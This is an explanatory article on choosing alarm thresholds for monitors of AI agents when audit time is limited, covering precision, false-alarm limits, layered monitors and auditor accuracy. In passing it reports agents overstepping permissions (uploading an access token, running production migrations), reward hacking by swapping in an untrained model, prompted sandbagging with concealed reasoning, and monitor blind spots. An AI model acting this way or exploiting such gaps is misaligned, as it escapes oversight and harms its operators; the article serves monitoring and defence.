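# Setting alarm thresholds for AI monitors with a fixed audit budget and few real examples of misbehaviour

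## What an alarm threshold decides

An alarm threshold for an AI monitor is the suspicion score above which the record of an agent's work goes to a human reader. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, reading the conversation so far and then writing text or calling a tool, such as a command line or a mail client, until the task ends. The full record of one task is a trajectory, which includes the instructions, the model's stated reasoning, its actions and their results. Organisations that run many agents produce far more trajectories than their staff can read, so a second system, the monitor, scores them first. The monitor may be another language model with a prompt that describes what to look for, or a small classifier that works on the text or on the agent's activations (the numbers a neural network computes internally as it runs). It gives each trajectory a single suspicion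 score, which should be higher the more likely the trajectory is to contain misbehaviour.

The scale of the score is a convention. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) uses 1 to 10 and averages several answers from the same monitor. A trajectory whose score reaches the threshold raises an alarm, and an auditor reads it and decides whether anything was wrong. The audit budget is the number of trajectories that auditors can read in a given period.

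An AI agent can misbehave without malice. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from an internal log. In one, the company's coding agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster; in another, it attempted migrations against a production database. Anthropic attributes these to overeagerness, meaning the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had allowed. An auditor would want to see such cases whatever the motive.

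The alarm threshold determines how far auditors read down the monitor's ranking of the week's trajectories, and therefore which ones they never see. Moving the threshold does not change the scores or the ranking, so the monitor gets no better at telling good trajectories from bad.

### A week of alarms

Suppose an organisation's agents complete 100,000 trajectories a week and its auditors can read 500 of them, or 0.5%. Suppose also that 10 of the 100,000 contain serious misbehaviour, though the organisation doesn't know this number. The organisation sets the threshold so that exactly 500 trajectories raise an alarm, and 8 of the 10 bad ones are among them.

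| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour | 8 (true positives) | 2 (false negatives, or misses) | 10 |
| Benign | 492 (false positives) | 99,498 (true negatives) | 99,990 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Four quantities follow from the table:

- Prevalence is the share of all trajectories that contain misbehaviour, here 10 in 100,000, or 0.01%.
- Recall is the share of misbehaving trajectories that raise an alarm, here 8 in 10, or 80%.
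- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign trajectories that raise an alarm, here 492 in 99,990, or about 0.49%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are real misbehaviour, here 8 in 500, or 1.6%.

An auditor in this organisation reads about 62 trajectories for every real case. Precision is this low because misbehaviour is rare, not because the monitor is poor. If the auditors picked 500 trajectories a week at random, they would find a case about once every twenty weeks. With the monitor they find eight a week, provided they recognise misbehaviour when they read it.

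The dependence on prevalence is exact. Write p for prevalence and N for the number of trajectories. Then pN trajectories misbehave, and p·recall·N of them raise an alarm. The other (1 − p)N are benign, and (1 − p)·FPR·N of those raise an alarm too. Precision is the first number of alarms divided by the sum of both, and N cancels:

precision = p·recall / [p·recall + (1 − p)·FPR]

With p = 0.0001, recall = 0.8 and FPR = 0.00492, the formula again gives 0.016. For half of the alarms to be real at the same recall, the two terms in the denominator would have to be equal. That would require an FPR of about 0.008%, or 8 false alarms in a week of nearly 100,000 benign trajectories.

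Recall is calculated only from the misbehaving row of the table and the FPR only from the benign row, so neither changes with the prevalence of bad trajectories, as long as the scores within each row keep the same distribution. A tester can therefore measure both rates on a collection that is half attacks. Precision uses both rows, so a figure from such a collection must be recalculated for a deployment's prevalence before it applies there. For example, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested detectors of ordinary task failures, not misbehaviour, on 165 runs, of which 144 had failed. Precision stayed near 0.97 to 0.99 across the thresholds it tried. At the threshold with a 10% FPR, one detector had a recall of 0.632. With those rates, the formula puts precision at 0.25 if 5% of runs fail and at 0.06 if 1% do. The paper concludes that a team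 should choose its threshold based on how many alarms it can handle.

### Accuracy, F1 and the area under the curve

Accuracy, the share of all trajectories that the monitor classifies correctly, is close to useless here. The monitor in the example has 8 true positives and 99,498 true negatives in the week, which gives an accuracy of 99.5%. A monitor that never raised an alarm would score 99.99%, because it would classify all 99,990 benign trajectories correctly. It would score higher because accuracy counts false alarms and missed cases equally, and the working monitor makes 492 false alarms, the less serious error, to find 8 cases.

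The F1 score is a common remedy. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The formula leaves out true negatives, so a large volume of uneventful traffic cannot inflate the score. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations for medical imaging, strongly favours F1 over accuracy for rare outcomes, but it counts an outcome as rare when fewer than 40% of patients have it. F1 also depends on how common bad trajectories are. The monitor in the example scores 0.03 when 0.01% of trajectories are bad, but with the same threshold it would score 0.89 on a test set with equal numbers of good and bad trajectories. Pramod and colleagues leave F1 out of their evaluation because misuse is rare in the world but common in a benchmark built to study it.

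Choosing a threshold by F1 can also lead to the wrong choice. Suppose the organisation raised its threshold until only 10 trajectories a week set off an alarm, 4 of them real. F1 would rise from 0.03 to 0.40, but the auditors would miss six cases a week instead of two and would have time to read 490 more trajectories. A false alarm does little harm when auditors already have time set aside to read it, but it still lowers F1, which doesn't take the audit budget into account.

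Papers on monitors often lead with a third number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The curve plots recall against FPR at every threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad trajectory scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC measures ranking without depending on a threshold, it is convenient for comparing monitors but a poor guide to the alarms that any one of them will raise. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) attributes the problem to an intuitive but wrong interpretation of specificity, which is one minus the FPR. A specificity of 99.5% looks excellent, but in the example it means 492 false alarms and 8 real ones.

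Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured this effect in detectors meant to catch agents that follow instructions planted by an attacker. In the eleven published evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. They also trained their own detectors and set each threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. One detector, a logistic regression on which tools the agent called and how it used them, had an AUROC of 0.879. With attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision was 0.076, or 12.2 false alarms for each true one. A small neural network that read the sequence of tool calls had a modestly higher AUROC of 0.936, but its precision was three times as high, at 0.238. Most of that difference came from the FPR, which was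 4.5% for the network and 19.2% for the regression. In the running example, an FPR of 19.2% would mean about 19,000 alarms a week for auditors who can read 500.

### Fixing the budget first

A team with a fixed staff can review only so many false alarms, so it is better to set the threshold from that limit than from a target recall. Evaluations of monitors for human review usually do this. They fix the share of honest trajectories that people could review, often a few percent or less, set the threshold to match, and report the share of staged attacks that the monitor catches at that threshold. Pramod and colleagues, for instance, report recall at a false positive rate below 10%. In *Simple Features Beat Most AI Control Monitors*, Debsarkar and Nahata (2026) let their monitor flag 2% of honest programs. It then caught 78% of the deliberate flaws that one group of older models had hidden in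 code and 61% of those hidden by a newer model.

A recall figure like this depends on the audit budget. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the best monitors it tried caught 80% to 90% of bad runs at an FPR of 5%. An organisation with 100,000 trajectories a week would have to read about 5,000 to get that result. If it can read only 500, it must set a stricter threshold, and recall can only stay the same or fall. METR sees significant room for improvement where a team can accept only a very small number of false positives. The 80% recall in the running example is therefore a demanding assumption for a tight budget.

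### Staged misbehaviour, natural misbehaviour and unfaithful reasoning

To measure recall, a tester needs trajectories known to be bad. Most of these are staged, meaning that somebody produced them on purpose by attacking the agent, instructing it to misbehave or training a model to have a particular fault. Natural misbehaviour occurs in ordinary use or training without anyone asking for it. METR's MALT collection contains both. In one staged case, METR instructed a model to underperform without being caught, and the model planned in its reasoning to act like a weaker model and make some errors. METR then had another model edit the reasoning to remove mentions of the instruction. In one natural case, an agent was asked to make a training script run faster while still training the model. It put a link to the original model, which had not been through that training, where the trained model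 should go.

Natural examples of misbehaviour are hard to find. MALT has 1,505 prompted runs and 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking, METR's term for attempts to bypass or ignore the constraints of a task. When METR searched its existing runs for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, it found none, so the recall it reports for sandbagging relies on runs in which the model was prompted to sandbag. These runs may not show real sandbagging. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that a model in a scenario that invites deception may only be role-playing.

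Unfaithful reasoning is different from misbehaviour, although a monitor can easily confuse them. Reasoning is unfaithful when it misreports or omits what actually produced the answer or action. Suppose a user asks an agent to choose between two software libraries and mentions that a colleague likes the first. The agent picks the first because of that remark, but its stated reasoning discusses only speed and documentation. The choice may still be a good one. For the purposes of a threshold, this trajectory is benign and an alarm on it is a false positive. An agent can also misbehave while describing its action accurately, as the agent that swapped in the original model did when it cheated and included a line in its code describing the substitution.

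Harmless trajectories with unfaithful reasoning therefore belong in the benign row of the table. If they score higher than the rest of that row, they will use up part of the audit budget, and how much depends on how common they are. Abbasi and colleagues saw a similar effect with "hard negatives", trajectories that contain no attack but are hard to distinguish from one. Their logistic regression raised an alarm on 11.8% of plain benign trajectories and 38.7% of hard negatives. With attacks still at 2%, precision was 0.117 if all the harmless traffic was plain and 0.039 if all of it was hard negatives. An FPR is an average over the benign traffic the tester collected, so it changes with the mix of that traffic.

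### Two questions

An organisation like the one in the example has two things to settle. One is where to set the threshold, given the hours its auditors have. It has plenty of data for this, because almost every trajectory it handles is benign and a single week produces 100,000 scores.

The other question is how far to believe the recall figure, and there is little data to answer it. Anthropic's classifier for its coding agent, which blocks single actions and does not send trajectories to an auditor, missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real overeager actions. The two sets contain different kinds of misbehaviour, so the gap is not due only to one set being synthetic, but anyone who had seen only the synthetic result would have expected fewer misses on the real actions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a miss rate of 7% on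 a later set of synthetic attacks and warns against taking it as the miss rate on real traffic.

Auditors also cannot tell from the alarms alone that a recall figure is inflated. If ten trajectories went wrong in a week and recall on natural misbehaviour were 40% rather than 80%, the auditors would still receive 500 trajectories, but would find four real cases instead of eight. They would also find four if recall were 80% and only five trajectories had gone wrong.

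## Turning auditor time into a false-alarm limit

A team usually knows its audit budget first as hours of staff time. Suppose the auditors in the running example have 100 hours a week for reading and an average audit takes ten minutes. They can then complete 600 audits. If the team holds back 100 of these for trajectories picked at random from those that raised no alarm, as a way of looking for misses, 500 remain for alarms. In general, with H hours, t hours per audit and a share s held back for random checks, the number of alarms the team can handle is

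A = (1 − s)·H / t

With H = 100 and both t and s equal to 1/6, A is 500. To turn this into a false-positive rate, set A equal to the expected number of alarms, N·[p·recall + (1 − p)·FPR], and solve:

FPR = (A/N − p·recall) / (1 − p)

For 100,000 trajectories, a prevalence of 0.01% and a recall of 80%, this gives a limit of 0.492%, as in the running example. The team doesn't know the prevalence or the recall, but it can ignore both when misbehaviour is this rare and use A/N, which is 0.5%. The shortcut fails when misbehaviour is common. If 0.5% of trajectories were bad and the monitor caught 80% of them, real cases would take up 400 of the 500 audits and the limit on false alarms would drop to about 0.1%.

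The ten minutes should be an average over everything auditors will read. Nearly all of that is false alarms, but real cases take longer. If each of the eight real cases in a week needed two hours of follow-up, they would use 16 hours, and the other 84 hours would cover 504 ordinary audits instead of 592. A team that timed its auditors only on quick dismissals would overestimate how many audits it could do.

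The number of alarms also varies from week to week. Even if trajectories raised alarms independently and averaged 500 a week, the weekly count would have a standard deviation of about 22, and the queue would overflow in roughly half of all weeks. An average of 455 would leave room for a week two standard deviations above normal. Real alarms probably vary more, because one broken tool can make hundreds of agents behave oddly on the same day. In quiet weeks, auditors can spend the spare hours on random checks.

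### Actions, sessions and whole trajectories

This arithmetic works only if the monitor raises alarms on the same unit that auditors read. Suppose the monitor scores single actions and a typical trajectory has 40 of them. If false alarms were independent, an FPR of 0.5% per action would flag 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or 18%, of benign trajectories, and the auditors would receive about 18,000 trajectories a week. Keeping the trajectory rate at 0.5% would require a rate per action of about 0.0125%, or one in 8,000. False alarms within a trajectory tend to cluster, so the real share would be lower than 18%. Counting trajectories with at least one alarm gives a better estimate than the formula.

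Scoring single actions lets an alarm come before the damage is done, but detecting misbehaviour that shows only as a pattern requires scoring longer units. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) tests fraud detectors for AI agents that spend money. Some of its attacks use payments that are each within the rules, for example by splitting a large sum into small ones. It labels only whole sessions, which are sequences of actions by one agent.

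The logs also have to identify the unit. In the production data that Srivastava and Paul used, only 0.47% of settled payments carried a session identifier, while all of them carried the agent's identifier, so their detectors keep a history for each agent. The cost of review also favoured working by agent. The median payment was $0.007, and they assumed that one human review costs $1, or 143 times as much. Even at ten cents a review, running the detectors cost 1.3 times the value of the payments they protected. They conclude that at such prices a person can't examine individual payments, only an agent against which enough evidence has built up. The problem disappears for larger payments, with break-even at a median payment of around five cents.

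Every term of the budget depends on the unit being reviewed. If the organisation in the example reviewed a week of each agent's work instead of each trajectory, it would have far fewer units to score, but each audit would take much longer than ten minutes.

### One limit for several detectors

Most monitoring systems have more than one detector. A team might run one for data theft, another for tampering with tests and a third for destructive commands, and send a trajectory to an auditor if any of them raises an alarm. If each detector is given the full false-alarm limit, the combined system can exceed that limit even when every detector stays within it. Srivastava and Paul report that seven detectors, each fitted to a 10% limit, together sent 47% of cases to review.

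The measured 47% suggests that the seven detectors' false alarms overlapped only slightly more than independent ones would. If each detector independently flagged 10% of benign cases, 0.9⁷, or 48%, of those cases would go unflagged and the other 52% would go to review. The total would be 70% if no two detectors ever flagged the same benign case, and 10% if they all flagged the same ones. In the running example, seven independent detectors with false-alarm rates of 0.5% each would produce about 3,400 false alarms a week, while the auditors can read 500.

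One remedy is to divide the limit equally among the detectors. With seven detectors and a 10% limit, each gets about 1.4%, which keeps the total at or below 10% however their false alarms overlap. This is simple, but it wastes budget when the overlap is large, and it gives a useless detector as large a share as a good one. Srivastava and Paul instead combined the detectors' outputs into one score and applied the limit to that score, calibrating it on clean traffic, because auditors' time depends on the total number of cases they receive, whichever detector flagged them. On fresh clean traffic, three independent runs of the combined system flagged 6.5%, 7.6% and 7.2% of cases, all within the 10% limit.

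A 7 from one monitor may be as unusual as a 9 from another, so a team needs to put scores on a common scale before combining them. It can do this by replacing each score with the share of benign traffic that scores at least as high on that monitor. It can also give more of the budget to the monitors that find more real cases per false alarm, if it has enough known cases to tell which those are.

A larger audit budget doesn't always raise recall. When Srivastava and Paul refitted the same system to false-alarm limits of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, it caught 26%, 44%, 44% and 69% of attacks. Going from 5% to 10% doubled the reviewers' work without catching a larger share of attacks. At the 10% limit, the system did no better than chance on eight of the twenty kinds of fraud. For one of them, overcharging by an otherwise honest seller, recall was 3%, because honest prices vary by about as much as the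 overcharge. To do better, the system would have had to refuse roughly a fifth of legitimate traffic. The traffic was synthetic and each kind of attack had only about 30 examples, so the recall figures for individual kinds are rough. Still, a team whose recall levels off in a similar way would gain more from a better detector than from more auditors.

### Separate limits for severity levels

An alarm can wake an engineer at night or stop the agent, rather than just add a case to the review queue. False alarms do more harm in those cases, so each response needs its own limit. Srivastava and Paul set two thresholds on the same combined score, one that allowed the highest-scoring 10% of clean cases to go to review and one that allowed the top 1% to be blocked.

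Their system blocked 0.9%, 1.9% and 1.5% of clean cases in the three runs, exceeding the stricter limit in two of them. The scores took only a few distinct values, and a noticeable share of clean cases received the highest one. A threshold above that value would have blocked nothing, so they accepted the overshoot and reported it. A team that wants to page someone for only one benign trajectory in 10,000 will have the same difficulty with a monitor that scores from 1 to 10. Averaging several scores for each trajectory gives finer steps.

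Severity can also refer to the potential harm rather than the monitor's score. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a highest-priority alert for likely violations of a critical security boundary. The alert pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A false alarm can therefore halt a training run, but a missed violation may let an agent escape containment. A team might reasonably accept more false alarms per real case here than for, say, an agent that exaggerates its test results.

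The limits for pages and routine alarms must still fit within the total audit budget. If the organisation in the example allows 20 pages a week and audits each one, it has 480 audits left for routine alarms. The 20 pages correspond to an FPR of about 0.02%, and auditors will probably need more than ten minutes for each.

### Cheap monitors before costly ones

Running a strong language model over every trajectory is expensive, so large developers arrange monitors in stages. A cheap monitor scores every trajectory and passes a small share to a more expensive monitor, which passes a smaller share to people to read. The table shows how three such stages could produce the 500 alarms in the running example.

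| | Share of benign passed on | Share of misbehaving passed on | Benign left | Misbehaving left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All trajectories | | | 99,990 | 10 |
| Classifier on activations | 10% | 95% | 9,999 | 9.5 |
| Language model that reads the trajectory | 20% | 95% | 2,000 | 9.0 |
| Agent that investigates | 24.6% | 90% | 492 | 8.1 |

Multiplying the shares that each stage passes on gives the whole system an FPR of 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.246, or 0.492%, and a recall of 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90, or 81%. Each stage's own FPR is far above the 0.5% limit. The first stage can have an FPR of 10% because its false alarms take up computer time, not auditor time. But it can't miss much, because later stages only check what it flags, so the system's recall can't be higher than the first stage's.

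The multiplication is exact only if each share is conditional, meaning it was measured on trajectories that all the earlier stages had flagged. Testing each stage separately can give badly misleading results, especially for false alarms. Suppose the language model in the second row, tested on all benign traffic, flags 2%. If its false alarms were independent of the classifier's, the two together would pass 0.10 × 0.02, or 0.2%, which is 200 trajectories a week. But an odd-looking benign trajectory often triggers more than one monitor. If the classifier also flags everything the language model flags, the two together pass 2%, or 2,000 trajectories a week. This is the case in the table, where the language model flags 20% of the tenth of traffic that reaches it, which is 2% of all traffic. A team that assumed independence would have planned for a tenth of the real load on the third stage.

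Recall is less sensitive to the independence assumption when each stage has high recall on its own. Two stages that each catch 95% of bad trajectories when tested alone will together catch between 90% and 95%, however their misses overlap. If each catches only 60%, their combined recall could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, with 36% under independence, and only a test of the stages in sequence can show the actual figure.

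If two monitors work side by side and either can raise an alarm, overlapping misses reduce recall. In a sequence where both must flag a trajectory, a case that either misses is lost, so recall is highest when their misses coincide. Running monitors in sequence saves money, but the later monitor can't catch what the earlier one missed. A team that wants a backup has to give the later monitor some trajectories that the earlier one didn't flag.

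### OpenAI's layered system

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) describes a sequence of this kind for the company's own models. Layer 0 is a set of activation probes, which are small classifiers that run on the model's activations. Layer 1 is a model-based reviewer, layer 2 is an investigative agent, and layer 3 is an automated investigation. Human responders come last.

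NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* explains what each layer does. OpenAI set the probes to catch as much as possible and accepted the resulting false alarms. The reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, the investigative agent reconstructs the sequence of events and can read the available transcripts and run code in isolation to do so. On sensitive work, layer 3 then compares the transcript with outside evidence, such as network logs, before deciding whether to alert a person. High-priority security alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes, and some critical ones pause the work automatically.

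The system splits cases by the severity of their consequences. Security investigators handle cases where someone may have to intervene at once, and alignment investigators handle cases where the behaviour may only deserve study. Each kind of case takes up different people's time, so each can have its own false-alarm limit.

OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes did not flag. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*, it does so because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown kinds of misalignment. The sample gives the team information about the probes' misses but adds little to recall directly. If the probes caught 90% of bad trajectories, a random 5% of the remainder would raise the share passed on to 90.5%. If they flagged 10% of benign traffic, the sample would raise that share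 to 14.5%, increasing the reviewer's work by almost half.

Second, some traffic skips the probes. Reinforcement learning training runs on OpenAI's most capable models, and all internal use of its coding agent Codex, go straight to the reviewer. The reviewer checks this traffic at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. The first factor in the product is therefore 1 for both recall and false alarms. Skipping the probes cannot lower recall, but the reviewer has to read all of this traffic, and the later layers receive more false alarms. A single recall figure for the whole system would average over two different sequences of layers.

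Compute also limits how much a team can monitor. In August, OpenAI estimated that an earlier form of this monitoring added roughly 20% to the inference compute of the workloads it covered, with large differences between workloads. Inference compute is the compute used to run a model, as opposed to training it. A team can estimate its own figure by multiplying the compute each stage uses by the share of traffic that reaches it and adding the results. If a reviewer uses 10% as much compute as the agent's own run and an investigation uses as much as the whole run, then reviewing every run and investigating 2% of them adds 12%. If a probe that adds no compute first screens the runs and passes 15% to the reviewer, the reviewer's part falls from 10% to 1.5%.

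Human review time, at the end of the sequence, is even scarcer, and OpenAI mostly leaves that review to outside customers themselves. NDTV Profit reports that external monitoring doesn't routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's reviewers. Where automatic intervention is possible, the system can pause the conversation and show the user what it found, and business customers can send alerts to their own security teams. Each customer then has its own audit budget, and a false-alarm limit that suits OpenAI's staff may not suit a firm with two security engineers.

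OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes monitoring that covers all internal deployments that use tools and most other settings. It presents monitoring as one of several protections, along with sandboxes that restrict what a model can reach, so that if one fails, others may still prevent harm. A sandbox does back up a monitor in this way, but the stages inside the monitor mostly don't back each other up, apart from the random 5%.

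The layers may also weaken together. The model card for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a substantial decrease in how well monitors can detect problems from the model's stated reasoning. Both the reviewer and the investigative agent read that reasoning, so the conditional recall of both could fall at once, and a team would have to measure each again instead of reusing figures from an older model. Network logs don't depend on the reasoning, but layer 3 checks them only for cases that the earlier layers passed on.

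Other companies use a similar design to monitor users rather than AIs. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use probes first and language models second to catch users who seek dangerous help. The arithmetic of the stages is the same in both cases.

### What auditors miss

So far every bad trajectory that reached an auditor counted as found. An auditor can read a bad trajectory and see nothing wrong, and the share they do recognise, their sensitivity, is one more factor in the product:

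share of misbehaviour found = monitor recall × auditor sensitivity

The best evidence on how low this factor can be comes from *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026). A human researcher, standing in for a capable AI system, carried out ten research projects honestly and produced twelve further versions with deliberately misleading conclusions. Twenty-five auditors made 104 audits of the 22 full records, called traces. For each audit, they had 90 minutes of working time and two AI-written audits to start from, and they could use further AI help and run experiments. They then gave a credence, from 0% to 100%, that the trace was sabotaged.

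The credences hardly separated sabotaged traces from honest ones, with medians of 54% and 40% respectively and an AUROC of only 0.59. Shenoy and colleagues resampled both projects and auditors to get a 95% interval of 0.37 to 0.77, so the data are consistent with anything from worse than chance to moderately useful. More time may have helped a little, as AUROC was 0.51 after 30 minutes and 0.56 after an hour, but the interval for the improvement includes zero.

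An auditor's credence, like a monitor's output, is a score with a threshold. The table applies the rates that Shenoy and colleagues measured to the running example, in which 8 real cases and 492 false alarms reach the auditors each week.

| Credence at which the auditor reports a case | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Monitor recall × sensitivity | False reports a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
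| 30% | 82% | 73% | 66% | 359 |
| 50% | 55% | 35% | 44% | 171 |
| 54% | 51% | 31% | 41% | 153 |

With the middle row's figures, if a monitor catches eight of ten bad trajectories, the auditors would identify four or five of them. They would also report 171 benign trajectories, so about 2.5% of their reports would be right, only slightly more than the 1.6% of alarms that were right before the audit. Shenoy and colleagues make the same point about auditing trajectories that no monitor has filtered. At the 50% credence threshold and a prevalence of 1%, about 1.6% of the auditors' reports would be correct.

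These rates are probably too pessimistic for most of what an ordinary monitor flags. The auditors faced an expert who knew the honest result in advance and was trying to avoid detection. They also had to judge an entire research project, in which honest mistakes can look like sabotage, whereas the log clearly shows when an agent has uploaded an access token. But the auditors had 90 minutes per audit, compared with ten in the example. At 90 minutes each, 100 hours would be enough for 66 audits. If the team kept a sixth of them for random checks, 55 would be left for alarms, and the false-alarm limit would fall from 0.5% to about 0.055%.

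The best audit length is therefore the one that maximises the share of misbehaviour found, which is the monitor's recall multiplied by the auditors' sensitivity. Suppose that doubling each audit from ten to twenty minutes raised sensitivity from 50% to 70%, but cut the number of alarms the team could audit from 500 to 250, and that the stricter threshold this required lowered recall from 80% to 70%. The share found would rise from 40% to 49%, so the longer audits would be worth it. If recall instead fell to 50%, the share would drop to 35%. A team therefore needs to measure both recall and sensitivity before choosing.

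Adding a second auditor helps less than one might expect. The sabotaged traces contained 33 planted flaws, and a single audit missed a given flaw 74% of the time. If misses were independent and equally likely for every flaw, the four or five audits that each flaw received would have missed about 8 of the 33. But there were 16 flaws that no human auditor identified, even partially. Some flaws were hard for everyone, and more audits by similar people don't find those.

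In a study by Shenoy and colleagues, the best of nine AI auditors did at least as well as people, using the same traces but no experiments or supplied audits. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached an AUROC of 0.74 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.73, while weaker models scored near or below the human auditors. Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the planted flaws, against 17% for people. The intervals for the differences from human auditors include zero, clearly for AUROC and narrowly for identification, so the AI auditors' lead is likely but not certain. Even an AUROC of 0.74 would be far too low at a prevalence of 0.01%. AI and human auditors found partly different flaws, so an AI auditor may be a better second reader than another person. After the researchers pooled every report, 13 of the 33 flaws were still not fully identified.

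### Rare cases and attention

The auditors in that study knew that about half of the traces were sabotaged. In the running example, only 1.6% of alarms are real, and there is reason to think that people miss a larger share of real cases when those cases are rare.

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, as a laboratory version of baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues found it again in further experiments in 2007 and traced it to a shift in criterion, meaning that people could tell the images apart as well as before but demanded more evidence before answering yes. In the table above, such a shift would correspond to moving from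 a credence of 30% towards 54%, which lowers sensitivity by 31 points.

The effect also occurs among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's screening service. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during this normal work, but only 12% of the same cancers in a later session where half of the images showed cancer.

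It is uncertain how much of this applies to auditors. The laboratory volunteers made a decision every few seconds, and part of the effect may come from hasty answers. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect largely vanished when people could correct their last response, but Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that with harder images people still missed many rare targets even when they could make corrections. An auditor spends minutes on a text, can go back to it, and may have the monitor's explanation of what looked wrong, so the size of the visual effect can't serve as an estimate for auditors. The shift in criterion is more general, since a person who has dismissed sixty alarms in a row has good grounds to expect that the next one is false too. A sensitivity figure from a test set that is half misbehaviour is therefore best treated as an upper estimate for the real queue.

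In the 2007 experiments, short periods of practice with frequent targets and full feedback kept people's criterion steady during later stretches when targets were rare. A team could do something similar by mixing known cases of misbehaviour into the queue and telling auditors afterwards which they were. Reviewing thirty a week would take five of the 100 hours and raise the share of bad trajectories in the queue from about 1% to 6%. The random checks should go into the same queue unlabelled, because an auditor who knew that a trajectory had raised no alarm would have even less reason to expect misbehaviour in it.

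## Setting the threshold from ordinary traffic

The organisation in the running example now needs to find the suspicion score that corresponds to its false-alarm limit of 0.5%. It can do this without any examples of misbehaviour, because the false-positive rate depends only on how benign trajectories score. It runs the monitor over a sample of ordinary trajectories and sorts the scores from highest to lowest. In a sample of 2,000, 0.5% is ten trajectories, so the threshold is the tenth-highest score. Any later trajectory that scores above it raises an alarm.

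Srivastava and Paul set the thresholds in their fraud benchmark in this way, and recall on the attacks played no part in the fit.

### Capping one error

This procedure follows the approach to hypothesis testing that the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed in the 1930s, which caps one kind of error and then minimises the other within that cap. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* describes the prior probabilities of the two hypotheses as unknown in this approach, which suits a team that doesn't know how common misbehaviour is.

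When a monitor's scores are fixed, lowering the threshold can only add alarms, so the lowest threshold within the limit minimises the second error and gives the highest recall that this monitor can offer. That recall could be 80% or 8%, depending on the monitor, and benign traffic can't be used to estimate it.

Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, adapted the idea to classifiers. They usually cap the more serious error, such as telling a cancer patient that they are healthy, whereas a monitoring team caps the less serious one, false alarms, to stay within its audit budget. Capping misses would require scored examples of the rare class. Tong and colleagues tried this on historical data about mass killings by states, where only 60 of 6,365 observations came before a killing. With false alarms limited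 to 40% of the other observations, the lowest cap on missed killings that the best model could meet with 90% confidence was 20%.

### The order-statistic rule

The tenth-highest of 2,000 scores is only an estimate of the right threshold, and another 2,000 trajectories would give a different one. Tong and colleagues tested this kind of estimate on 1,000 simulated data sets of 1,000 scores each. In each data set, they picked the lowest threshold that kept the observed error within 5%. Only about half of these thresholds had a true error below 5%. Cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and averages the error over them, did no better.

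Their remedy is to move a few places up the ranking, by an amount that one can calculate exactly. Let α be the limit, and let c be the score that exactly a share α of all benign traffic exceeds. The team doesn't know c. If it uses the m-th highest of n benign scores as its threshold, the threshold is too low when it falls below c, and that happens when at most m − 1 of the sampled scores lie above c. Each sampled score has a chance α of lying above c, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution:

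P(true FPR > α) = P(Bin(n, α) ≤ m − 1)

The formula holds for any score distribution, provided the sampled trajectories are independent of each other and were not used to build the monitor. If a developer has revised the monitor's prompt until these trajectories stopped raising alarms, their scores will be lower than those of new traffic.

With n = 2,000 and α = 0.5%, we expect ten scores above c. A threshold set at the tenth-highest score has about a 46% chance of breaking the limit. The chance falls to about 7% at the sixth-highest score and about 3% at the fifth-highest, so a team that accepts a risk of up to 5% should use the fifth-highest. The 5% is a convention, and *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same algorithm with a default risk of 10%, which would permit the sixth-highest here.

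The safer threshold leaves part of the audit budget unused. On average, a share m/(n + 1) of benign traffic scores above the m-th highest of n scores. For the fifth-highest of 2,000 scores, this share is 0.25%, so auditors who could read 500 alarms a week would typically get about 250. A larger sample leaves less of the budget unused, as the table shows for a limit of 0.5% and at most a 5% risk of exceeding it.

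| Benign trajectories in the sample | Threshold | Average false-positive rate | Average false alarms in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
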